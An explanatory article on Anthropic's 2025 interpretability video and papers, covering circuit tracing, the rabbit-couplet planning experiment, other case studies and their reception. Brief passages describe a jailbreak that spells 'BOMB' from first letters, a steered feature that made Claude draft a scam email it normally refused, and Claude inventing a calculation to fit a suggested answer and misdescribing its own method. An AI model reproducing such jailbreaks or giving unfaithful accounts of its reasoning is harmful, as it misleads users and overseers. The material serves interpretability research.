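# Anthropic's 2025 video "Tracing the thoughts of a large language model"

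## What the video says and how it was released

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* is a short explainer video about how Claude, Anthropic's language model, arrives at the words it writes. Anthropic published it on 27 March 2025 with a blog post of the same name and two research papers. The main example is a rhyming couplet about a man and a carrot, in which Claude appears to choose the rhyming word before it starts the second line.

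Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation and AI safety research company in *Unlocking AI understanding*, an undated information sheet for businesses. Claude is the name of both its family of models and the chatbot that runs on them.

### How a language model writes, and why people call it a black box

A language model continues text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, and a line break can be one too. The model takes in the text so far and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The system picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again on the longer text. Claude produces all of its output this way.

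The model learns how to rate those tokens through training. Engineers design a training procedure and a neural network, which is a large web of simple computing units with adjustable connections. During training, the network predicts the next token in a stretch of text. The procedure then compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the connections to make the right answer slightly more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the network predicts text well, and further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. Any methods it has for grammar, arithmetic or rhyme develop during training, without anyone specifying them.

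Fortune (2025), in its report on Anthropic's announcement, gave the usual explanation for calling a language model a "black box": people can know what prompt they give it and what output they get back, but how it gets from one to the other is obscure. The term is slightly misleading, because a developer can read every number inside its own model. The difficulty is interpreting those numbers, which have no labels. A single artificial neuron, one of the network's computing units, tends to respond to many unrelated things, and a single concept tends to involve many neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the common explanation, known as superposition: a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them.

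Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from the computations inside it. Anthropic's work in this field relies on features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that researchers can match to concepts such as "rabbit" or "Texas". To find features, the company has used dictionary learning, an older machine-learning technique that searches for patterns of neuron activity recurring across many different texts. With a good dictionary, researchers can describe the model's state at a given moment by a few active features instead of a great many active neurons. They label each feature by looking at the passages of text that activate it. These labels are human judgements, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) concedes that its notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

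### The explanations of May 2024

Anthropic had already tried to explain this work to the public in *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, a post published on 21 May 2024, ten months before the video. The post and the video's script open similarly. The post first describes a black box, where "something goes in and a response comes out", and then explains that opening the box doesn't necessarily help, because it contains a long list of numbers without clear meaning.

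In that post, Anthropic's researchers reported extracting millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that the public was using at the time. In October 2023, Anthropic had applied the same method, dictionary learning, to a very small model and found features for things like uppercase text and DNA sequences. One of the Sonnet features became active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and several other languages, and on a picture of the bridge. Close to it were features for related things, including Alcatraz Island, the Golden State Warriors and the Hitchcock film *Vertigo*. Other features were more abstract, such as one for bugs in computer code and one for "inner conflict".

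The patterns in a catalogue of this kind could in principle accompany a concept without affecting the model's output. Anthropic tested this by turning features up or down and watching what changed. Claude normally refused to write a scam email, but it drafted one when Anthropic turned the feature for scam emails up far enough. This is decent evidence that the features help cause what the model writes, and the 2025 video relies on the same kind of test.

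The bridge did more for a general audience than any of this. Anthropic opened a version of the chatbot with the bridge feature turned up on 23 May 2024, the date on the X post reproduced in TestingCatalog's *Introducing Golden Gate Claude*. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, this version would suggest spending ten dollars on the bridge toll, and would answer a request for a love story with a tale about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it for names for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", as he reports in *Golden Gate Claude* (Willison, 2024). The demonstration stayed online for 24 hours. Anthropic's researchers had changed only the strength of one internal pattern, and the company stressed that nobody had instructed the model to play a bridge or retrained it on texts about bridges.

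The 2024 work did not explain how features act on one another. Anthropic acknowledged in the post that knowing which representations a model has does not reveal how the model uses them, and that it had yet to find the circuits, the chains of features that lead from a prompt to an answer. The research behind the video concerns those circuits.

### The video from beginning to end

Deciphr AI's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a machine-made summary of the video, quotes the narration in order. The narration first describes AI as a black box: "Words go in and words come out", and nobody knows why the AI said what it said. It then explains that AIs "aren't programmed, but trained", and that during training they learn their own strategies for solving problems. Anthropic's blog post, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), is a little more careful, saying that language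 models "aren't programmed directly by humans". People write the code that builds and trains the network, but not the strategies it learns.

Anthropic then raises an obstacle familiar from 2024, that opening the box "isn't very helpful" to someone who cannot interpret the contents. It compares this to neuroscience, where researchers need tools to work out what is going on in a brain. The company often makes this comparison, which also appears in the information sheet alongside a mention of MRI and EEG. The comparison fits because brains and networks both consist of huge numbers of units whose roles nobody assigned. But AI researchers are better placed than it suggests because, unlike neuroscientists studying a living brain, they can record every unit exactly and run the same prompt again as often as needed.

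The narration then says that Anthropic has developed new ways to observe "some of an AI model's internal thought processes", and can see how concepts connect "to form logical circuits". A viewer could easily miss the words "some of". Anthropic's blog post explains that even on short, simple prompts the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that part of what researchers see may be an artefact of their tools.

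In the video's example, Anthropic gave Claude the first line of a poem, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and asked for the second. Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to the video, Claude registers "a carrot" and "grab it" and "thinks of" the word "rabbit", which makes sense with the carrot and rhymes with "grab it", before writing the rest of the line. The order matters because the rhyme seems to come first, whereas one might expect a model that produces one token at a time to write without much forethought and look for a rhyme only near the end of the line.

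To back this up, the video shows that "habit", which also rhymes with "grab it", was active at the same place as "rabbit". When the researchers damped down "rabbit" while the model was planning the line, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme also changed, from "like a starving" to "a powerful", to suit the new ending. If the damping had only blocked "rabbit" at the moment of writing it, Claude would have had to find another ending for "His hunger was like a starving". In the paper, Lindsey and colleagues place the planned word at the line break, before Claude has written any of the second line.

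The couplet experiment used the same operation that produced Golden Gate Claude in 2024. Anthropic made that chatbot by turning one feature up for entire conversations, which caused it to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge obsessively. For the couplet, researchers turned a concept down at a single point in the poem, and the model still wrote an ordinary, competent line of verse.

After the couplet, the narrator concludes that the planning result and the paper's other examples make sense only if the models are "really thinking, in their own way", about what they say. This goes further than the evidence on screen, which shows the order in which two words became active and what happened when researchers suppressed one of them. The claim is also stronger than the wording of the research paper, in which Lindsey and colleagues write that the model "displays signs of forward planning".

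The video closes by comparing Anthropic's research to neuroscience, which helps to treat diseases. Anthropic's "longer-term plan" is to use a deeper understanding of AI to make models safer and more reliable, and researchers who learn to "read the model's mind" could be more confident that it is doing what they intended. Anthropic presents this as a hope, and Lindsey and colleagues warn against exaggerating how ready their methods are for safety audits. They see a "very significant likelihood" that the present method would miss the computation that matters for safety, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence that a model is harmless. The video directs viewers who want more examples to the research page on Anthropic's website.

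### What Anthropic published alongside it

One paper, by Ameisen and colleagues, describes the method, which produces attribution graphs, diagrams of how features influenced one another and the output on a particular prompt. The other, by Lindsey and colleagues, applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released in October 2024 as its lightweight production model. The narration calls the model just "Claude". Anthropic announced the research on X and also put the text of the blog post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, with a note describing it as the company's blog post on the papers. Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* presented the papers as a follow-up to the research behind Golden Gate Claude.

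Under the video on YouTube, Anthropic summed up the finding by writing that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead", a sentence that also appears in the blog post. In the couplet, Claude planned seven words ahead, counting from the line break to "rabbit".

The quoted narration works through only one example, the couplet. The others are in the blog post, which covers much of the second paper. Several of them are at least as informative about Claude as the couplet.

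In one experiment, researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time and led to a concept of largeness, which Claude then expressed in the language of the question. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the languages share a conceptual space, perhaps a universal "language of thought". The sharing also seems to increase with model size, since Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. The blog post omits a complication that Lindsey and colleagues report in the paper: English is privileged in the circuitry and works as a kind of default for output.

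The researchers also asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A model could have memorised the answer, Austin, without using the fact that Dallas is in Texas. The researchers found features for Texas active at an intermediate step, and when they swapped these for features of California, Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce that answer. In the blog post, Anthropic again simplifies the paper's findings, contrasting combining facts with "regurgitating" an answer as though Claude did only the former. Lindsey and colleagues report that a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin exists alongside the two-step route.

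The blog post also covers mental arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, Claude uses one path to estimate the sum and another to work out the last digit exactly, then combines the two to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the standard schoolbook method of carrying the one. That isn't the method it used, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to understand a model by questioning it.

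Anthropic's researchers also studied made-up answers. They found that Claude declines to answer by default, and that a feature for familiar names switches this default off. Claude says which sport Michael Jordan played but declines to say anything about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers activated the features for known answers by hand, Claude said quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

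These examples are all successes, drawn from the roughly one quarter of prompts for which Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graphs gave satisfying insight. In the paper, the researchers call them "undoubtedly a biased sample" and offer them as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in a particular context, with no guarantee that it operates elsewhere. According to the blog post, understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

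## The experiments behind the video

People spend those hours reading a diagram of Claude's computation. To make such a diagram, Anthropic's researchers built a more readable approximation of Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced how its parts influenced one another. They then checked whether the original model behaved as the diagram predicted.

### Building a readable approximation

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for language models, which processes text through a stack of attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, so the computation at the end of a sentence can use a word from its beginning. MLP layers process the information at each position separately, and they contain the neurons that respond to many unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention layers and trained a substitute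 for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder.

The transcoder consists of features. Each feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP layer there and of every later one. If $a^{k}$ lists how active the features at layer $k$ are, the transcoder's estimate of the output of MLP layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^{k}$$

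where the matrix $W^{k \to \ell}$ holds what each feature at layer $k$ adds at layer $\ell$. Training brought this estimate close to the real output, with a penalty for having many features active at once. Without the penalty the result would be hard to read. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, but on average only 235 of them are active on a given token.

The replacement model combines the original attention layers with the transcoder, and it only roughly approximates the original model. For Haiku, the transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. For a smaller 18-layer research model, the replacement's top prediction for the next token matched the original's only half the time in a test that excluded the easiest predictions.

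The researchers therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt they study. They record the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one, and hold them fixed. They also add error nodes, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as Claude on that prompt, but the error nodes guarantee this match however poor the features are. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, but their share of the influence gives some idea of how much remains unexplained.

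### Tracing the route from Dallas to Austin

The researchers draw an attribution graph from this corrected version, for one output token at a time. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. An arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$$

which is the activity of the first feature multiplied by the weight of its connection to the second. With attention fixed, these influences simply add up, and the total arriving at a feature determines how active it is.

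Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning algorithm keeps those that matter most for the output, typically removing nine tenths of the nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes may still remain. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough, so the diagrams in the papers partly reflect human judgement.

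Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital features together raise the probability of "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut, an arrow directly from the Dallas features to features for saying "Austin".

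The graph describes the replacement model, so it provides only hypotheses about Claude itself. The researchers tested these by intervening in the original model. Normally, Claude gave "Austin" a probability of 98%. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, and the most likely answers became Albany and Sacramento, at about a third each. Claude still named a state capital, as expected if the "capital" part of the computation runs separately.

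To swap Texas for California, Lindsey and colleagues ran the same analysis on a prompt about Oakland and collected the California features. They inserted these into the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas features, and report that "Sacramento" then had a probability of 97%. Features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople" with a probability of 93%, but this took an injection four times as strong. The researchers suggest that anything other than a US state may fit less naturally into the circuit.

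The swap left the Dallas features fully active, so the shortcut was still available, but it was too weak to keep "Austin" as the answer. This result doesn't show how much the shortcut normally contributes, because the researchers had pushed the Texas features below zero, a level they never reach in ordinary use.

Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because the interventions work in a way that makes their effects on the earlier layers match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in what the model writes as the most important evidence. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once, tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. When they compared the corrected replacement model with the original more broadly, the two responded similarly one layer after a change, but their responses differed more over many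 layers. The method therefore provides better evidence for broad claims, such as that Texas features help to produce "Austin", than for the details of a graph.

### The couplet

According to Anthropic's blog post, the researchers set out to show that Claude does not plan its rhymes. They expected it to choose the rhyming word only at the end of the line. In that case, the graph for "rabbit" would show features for the rhyme and features for the meaning combining at that point.

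An important part of the circuit was at the newline, the line break before the second line. Features at the word "it" in "grab it" activated features for rhyming with that sound, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then made Claude more likely to end the line with "rabbit". They seem to be ordinary features for the word, much like those active when Claude reads about a rabbit, rather than features specific to planning.

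A word active at the line break counts as forward planning only if it helps cause the later word. Lindsey and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In one, they kept the line as far as "His hunger was like a starving" and looked only at the next word. In the other, Claude wrote the whole second line 500 times for each intervention.

| Change at the newline position | Ending after "His hunger was like a starving" | Last word when Claude wrote the whole line |
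|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% | it 30%, gift 1% |
| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
| Replace the "it" rhyme with an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% | glee 14%, see 5% |

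The effect on the last word is large. Suppressing "rabbit" made "habit" almost certain, even though "a starving habit" is an odd phrase. "Chimpanzee" is perhaps the nicest result in the table, because Claude still chose an animal but changed the sound.

The results for whole lines are messier than the video suggests. Claude wrote the "rabbit" line when the researchers took the most likely token at every step. With random sampling, only 22% of its lines ended in "rabbit", and more ended in "habit". Suppressing "rabbit" nearly eliminated that ending, but it also made "habit" rarer, and more lines ended in "it". The replacement shown in the video, "a powerful habit", comes from a third version of the experiment, in which the line already began "His hunger was". These results don't undermine the causal claim, but they show that "rabbit" was one of several likely endings.

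The researchers also tested whether the location mattered. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one token after another, which raised the probability of "green" only when they did it at the newline. If the injection simply made "green" more likely in general, it should have worked at other tokens too.

In backward planning, the planned word shapes the words leading up to it. The researchers made a second graph, for the word "like" in the middle of the line. It showed that the same "rabbit" features at the line break also promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". Consistent with this, the "habit" line in the video has no comparison. This is better evidence of planning than the last word alone, because "like" doesn't rhyme with anything in the poem and has little to do with rabbits.

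All of this concerns one couplet. In a wider test, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, a poem about moonlight ended its second line with "the meadow's verdant green". The scoring may have been a little loose, as one of the printed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare". More importantly, the 70% measures how often Claude followed a plan the researchers had supplied, not how often it makes one itself.

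### Three languages and some other cases

For the question about the opposite of "small", Lindsey and colleagues examined 27 features in the parts of the circuit that seemed to be shared between languages. Twenty were active in English, French and Chinese, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs, which keep just the features that substantially influence the answer.

The interventions are stronger evidence that Claude shares features across languages. The researchers took features for synonyms from an English prompt and substituted them for the antonym features in all three languages. Claude then answered with a word like "little" or "tiny" in the language of the question. Features for "hot", also taken from English, made it answer "cold" in each language. The researchers could also change only the language of the answer. The synonym swap worked only with unnaturally strong injections,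 at about four times the features' normal activity.

To see whether this holds beyond a few short questions, the researchers compared the features active on whole paragraphs with those active on their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were much more specific to each language. Haiku had more overlap than the smaller model, and the difference was largest for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet. The researchers call English the default output partly because the shared features for largeness connect more directly to the English words "large" and "big", while other languages depend more on additional language-specific features.

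The feature that helps Claude add 6 and 9 in 36+59 also helped it predict the year in an academic citation, and swapping it for another addition feature changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. When the researchers asked for a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423 and suggested that the final answer was 4, Claude worked backwards from the 4 and invented a value for the cosine to fit. It also credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a well-known paper that he didn't write, apparently because his name was familiar enough to weaken its default of declining to answer. Suppressing the familiarity features eventually made it decline. In the reverse experiment, activating the features for unknown names did not stop Claude from answering about Michael Jordan.

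### The video's wording and the papers' caveats

Anthropic states without qualification that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead", but Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They can't tell whether Claude didn't plan in the other half or the transcoder lacked features for the words it was planning. They think planning is probably more widespread than their examples show, but say they are not claiming this.

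The same paper describes a case in which Claude did not look ahead the way it does when it writes couplets. The researchers studied a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, which asked Claude to put together the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make the result. Separate groups of features each promoted some of the letters of "BOMB", and the researchers conclude that Claude had no internal representation of the whole word until it had written it.

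The choice of examples also matters, because the method fell short on most prompts, and more often on some kinds than others. Lindsey and colleagues report that it struggles with long chains of reasoning, obscure names and prompts of more than about a hundred tokens, among other cases. It also does badly when the answer depends on what the model attends to, because the graphs take attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues show this with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Their graph traces Claude's answer, B, back to the option marked B, but doesn't explain how Claude identified 1945 as the correct year.

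These gaps are a serious problem for the hope, expressed in the video, of checking whether a model is doing what its developers intended. The conversations that a safety auditor would most want to examine may well be long and complicated. Lindsey and colleagues warn against exaggerating the method's readiness for audits, and their warning applies even to their successes. In the cosine experiment, they already had a clear guess about what they would find, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem would not have.

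## Reception and later use in public explanation

Journalists covered the papers and the blog post but largely ignored the video. The reports in TIME, Fortune and VentureBeat don't mention it, and neither does Willison's note on the release. An undated mirror of the video's YouTube page nevertheless showed 220,728 views.

### The first press reports

TIME gave the couplet the most prominence. Perrigo's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* opened with the carrot line and Claude's reply, then explained that the researchers had expected Claude to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. Kahn's (2025) Fortune article, *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*, began with the black box and gave poetry two sentences, without quoting the couplet. VentureBeat opened with a list of findings that started with poetry, and interviewed Anthropic researcher Joshua Batson.

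| Report | Comparison | Words for what Claude does | Limits passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perrigo, TIME | Microscope, brain imaging | "Thinking" in quotation marks, planning without them | The method captures a fraction of the computation; each prompt takes hours |
| Kahn, Fortune | fMRI brain scans | "Think" and "reason" in quotation marks, lying without them | The method is an approximation, may miss neurons that matter, leaves out attention and takes hours; scaling is unclear |
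| VentureBeat | Neuroscience, early anatomy | Planning, plotting, "genuine multi-step reasoning" | The method captures a fraction of the computation; analysis is laborious |

Most of these caveats are in Anthropic's blog post, but Kahn's point about attention is not, so it must have come from the papers or the researchers. None of the three reporters mentioned that Lindsey and colleagues had found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, or that they considered their examples a biased sample. Readers learned that the method was incomplete, but had little reason to doubt that Claude routinely plans its rhymes. Kahn came closest to a warning when he limited the planning to "certain kinds of tasks".

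VentureBeat closes with a slightly odd caveat, attributed to Batson, that knowing a model's representations isn't enough to know how the model uses them. Anthropic had said the same about its catalogue of features in May 2024, and the 2025 papers were an attempt to fill that gap.

Perrigo wrote that the new tool let researchers see "in perfect HD" which neurons, features and circuits were active. That is true of the neurons, but the features and circuits come from the replacement model, which only approximates Claude. Perrigo also reported an experiment that the video leaves out. When the researchers suppressed the rhyme feature, Claude ended the line with "jaguar", which fits the theme of hunger but does not rhyme.

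MIT Technology Review also used the popular brain-scan comparison, in a passage that tomatoguy quoted in *Anthropic can now track the bizarre inner workings*, a submission to the technology site Slashdot. The comparison understates the evidence from the couplet experiment, because a scan shows which areas are active during a task, whereas Anthropic's researchers changed the activity and watched the line change. Anthropic made a better comparison in its blog post, to neuroscientists who alter activity in part of a brain using electrical or magnetic currents.

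Kahn wrote that Claude can lie about its chain of thought to please a user. He based this on the cosine experiment, in which Claude worked backwards from a suggested answer. Lying usually means knowing the truth and intending to mislead. The experiment shows that Claude's written steps did not match its computation, which also happens when Claude explains how it added 36 and 59, where it has no obvious reason to deceive anyone. VentureBeat quoted the researchers' own terms, "bullshitting" and "motivated reasoning", which are more accurate.

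Trade publications mostly repeated Anthropic's imagery. Waters (2025), in *Anthropic Develops AI 'Microscope' to Reveal the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought*, wrote of "thought circuits" but kept "thinks" in quotation marks. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* quoted a more technical description from Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a research scientist at the company. She said the structures looked "a lot like associative memory", in which one item calls up related ones, and that IBM had observed similar behaviour in its own models.

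### What researchers and programmers made of it

Willison, who didn't mention the poem, singled out the finding that the model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages, which he thought hinted at "an intriguing level of generalization". He was also delighted that Anthropic had published the papers as web pages instead of PDFs.

The discussion under the blog post on the Alignment Forum and its sister site LessWrong was more detailed. In the LessWrong thread, one reader felt that the work came closer than any before it to explaining a model's computations rather than describing "cool-looking patterns" inside it. Another found it "shocking" that Anthropic had expected Claude not to plan, since even GPT-2, a much older model, wrote poetry that seemed to require some anticipation of the rhyme. A member of the research team replied that the team hadn't doubted planning in general,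 but had several hypotheses about this case, and planning was not the obvious favourite until they saw the evidence.

The couplet worked well as a demonstration partly because choosing "rabbit" is a discrete decision, and a method that breaks activity into separate features is good at finding such decisions. Much of what a model tracks, such as the general tone of a text, may be more continuous. The method could split something continuous into many small features that reflect the researchers' dataset more than the model. If this is right, success with a rhyme is weak evidence that the method would find something as diffuse as harmful intent.

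Other readers worried about the error terms and about how poorly the features' labels did in tests. The LessWrong moderator who chose the post for wider attention was impressed but uneasy. The moderator thought evidence of planning suggests "a much more typical, and potentially agentic mind" than the phrase "next-token predictor" implies. Calling the mind more typical seems fair, but inferring potential agency from a line of verse is a big step, because looking seven words ahead to a rhyme doesn't require any lasting goal.

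The most useful contribution to the thread came from Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who leads its interpretability research. A reader copied it from Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, where Olah had posted it. Olah separated two ideas that people combine when they say that a model "just predicts the next word". The first is that the model produces one word at a time, and the second is that it learns by making the actual next word more probable. The first is still true of a chatbot, but the second no longer strictly is, because later training uses a different objective.

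Olah then argued that predicting the next word well requires considering what comes after it. He gave an example that was not in the papers. If someone asks Claude what to call a person who studies the stars, Claude needs information about the next word, "astronomer", to begin its answer with "An" instead of "A". Olah called this "very, very small scale planning". Another reply in the thread extended the idea to code, since a Python programmer may declare what type of value a function returns before writing the function itself. These examples are good reasons to expect planning elsewhere, but they are not measurements of it.

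### Is it planning?

Anthropic's evidence is that features for more than one possible ending are active before Claude starts the second line, and that when researchers change these features, Claude writes a different line, including different words before the rhyme.

In *On the puzzling behavior of generative AIs*, the writer Paul Jorion accepts the observations but concludes that the model's foresight is an illusion. He calls the process "constraint-aware sequence sampling". In his account, the model generates candidate continuations, "either explicitly or implicitly", scores them for rhyme, rhythm and topic, and selects the one that fits best. He says it learned to do this because rhymes in its training data occur at predictable places and tend to suit the subject.

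The explicit version of this doesn't describe Claude very well, because Claude produces one token after another, and the researchers found features for individual candidate words rather than finished lines to be scored. The interventions are also evidence against a version in which the rhyme constraint acts only when the rhyme is due. Injecting "green" worked only at the line break, and a late constraint wouldn't explain why the "rabbit" features affected the word "like".

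The implicit version remains tenable, because Jorion could agree that the constraint takes the form of a particular word, is present early and shapes the sentence, and still call the process selection under learned constraints. He and Anthropic would then expect the same results from any intervention, so no intervention could settle the disagreement.

His account of where the behaviour comes from is also broadly compatible with Anthropic's, since Olah too thinks that models look ahead because this improves their predictions. Training explains why Claude has a mechanism for rhymes, and the attribution graph describes that mechanism.

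Whether Claude plans depends on the definition of planning. If it means holding a representation of a later word that helps cause the model to write that word, the couplet is an example, and "An astronomer" probably is too. Almost any competent language model might meet this definition. People often mean more by the word. Someone planning a dinner can compare two menus, reject one and say why. "Rabbit" and "habit" were active together, but Anthropic's experiments don't show Claude comparing the lines that would lead to them. Claude also gave a wrong account of how it does addition, so it might well describe this process wrongly if asked.

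Jorion's second, weaker objection is that Anthropic gives unrelated explanations for translation, rhyme, arithmetic and made-up answers, which makes him suspect that the researchers devised each one to fit. But there is no obvious reason why a network trained on an enormous variety of text would handle all of it with one mechanism. Jorion also ends his essay by asking ChatGPT why it had made a mistake and treating its reply as an illustration of the mechanism, although Anthropic's arithmetic example shows why such self-explanations deserve little trust.

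"Thinking" is harder to define in testable terms than "planning". Batson told VentureBeat that the research was turning "almost philosophical questions", such as whether models think or plan, into concrete scientific ones. This is largely true of planning, because the team could say in advance what they would see if Claude chose its rhyme at the last moment. They proposed no comparable test for the video's claim that models are "really thinking, in their own way", and it is hard to imagine a result from the couplet experiment that would have refuted it.

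Jorion accepts that language models "think by means similar to those of human beings", since both use neural networks. He would like to describe human behaviour, as well as that of models, in the vocabulary of statistics and optimisation. Olah told TIME that the debate had become polarised between people who believe that models understand as humans do and people who see them as fancy autocomplete. He hoped that both sides would start asking about mechanisms instead. The couplet experiment investigates a mechanism, but the video's final claim about "thinking" could revive the debate Olah described.

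### The couplet in later explanations

Anthropic's researchers kept using the rhyme. Emmanuel Ameisen, first author of the methods paper, discussed it in TWIML AI's *Exploring the "Biology" of LLMs with Circuit Tracing with Emmanuel Ameisen*. Batson told the story at length in Frazier, Batson and Patja (2025), *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works*, a podcast that Lawfare, a site about law and national security, published on 30 May.

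Batson's version is more careful than the video in places. He said that Claude had learned to plan ahead "at least in this poetry context", and that he had commissioned the experiment because he expected the opposite result. He also described the jailbreak in which Claude spelled out "BOMB" without any earlier representation of the word. Together, the two examples show that Claude sometimes looks ahead and sometimes doesn't, which the video doesn't show. Even so, he spoke freely of seeing Claude "thinking about" rabbit, and compared it to a person who speaks one word at a time with some idea of where the sentence is going.

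Batson also distinguished between explanation and interpretation, which is relevant to the dispute over vocabulary. When the tennis player Serena Williams misses a shot, a commentator might say that she was distracted. This is an explanation, which makes sense to people but may or may not be correct. An interpretation, in Batson's sense, would describe how she stepped, what her knee did and which muscles contracted too slowly. "Claude wanted a rhyme" is an explanation in this sense, while the attribution graph is an attempt at an interpretation.

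Kevin Frazier, the interviewer, asked how far courts could rely on the reasons an AI model gives for a decision. Batson suggested running the same case again with a fact removed to see whether the decision changes, or having one model write up the relevant facts and a second decide from that text alone. Neither method involves looking inside the model. When asked whether anyone could "solve" interpretability, he answered that people don't ask whether someone has solved biology. He said the field was "still in elementary school", but he expected to know much more within a year or two.

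In August 2025, Anthropic released a filmed discussion among its researchers. According to Digifella's *Anthropic Discussion about how LLM think* (2026), Stuart Ritchie of the company's research communications team opened by asking whether a language model is a "glorified auto-complete", a search engine or something that is "actually thinking", and said that nobody really knows. The March video had ended with an answer to that question.

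Anthropic's five-minute tutorial video *What happens when you talk to AI?* repeats the finding without the poem. According to its description, an AI writes one word at a time but "doesn't think one word at a time". This turns a result about some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's poems into a general claim about AI, which may be true but which the couplet cannot establish.

Outside Anthropic, the use of words like "think" for language models remained unsettled. Longreads' *What Is Claude?* (2026), which recommended a New Yorker feature about Anthropic by Gideon Lewis-Kraus, asked whether "think" is "even an applicable concept". Anthropic was less hesitant in 2026, writing on its interpretability team's page that models like Claude "talk in words but think in numbers" and describing a "mental workspace" holding thoughts that never appear in the output.

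### Doubts about the method, and a change of priorities

Brain scans can produce false findings, which makes the comparison with them awkward. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and, using standard methods of the time, found brain activity that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. They had run many statistical comparisons without correcting for the false positives this produces. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers face the same danger. They point out that several popular methods, sometimes including causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random connections, which have learned nothing.

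As a remedy, they want researchers to test each finding against an explicit alternative and quantify the uncertainty. The couplet experiment does reasonably well on the first point, because its results contradicted the rival hypothesis Anthropic started with. A false pattern in the graph would also be unlikely to make Claude write a sensible line ending in "green". The researchers' freedom to choose examples, layers and intervention strength is more of a concern, because it makes a striking result easier to find.

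Other critics question whether explaining a model's mechanisms will make AI safer. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, an overview of this line of research, estimates that 100 to 200 people work on it full-time and lists critiques such as *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* and *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific safety problems, with experiments to measure progress. Nanda supported the move in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) with an example from Anthropic. When Anthropic studied whether a Claude Sonnet model could tell that it was being tested, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction was more effective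 than more complex methods. Golden Gate Claude had worked in much the same way, without a map of any circuit.

Not everyone has become more pessimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, in which a network spreads each concept across many neurons. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image-recognition network. Cammarata reports that ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, make 99 to 100% of them easy to interpret. He believes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in much larger models too. If he is right, they could study a model's own neurons and may not need a replacement model like the one used to study the couplet.

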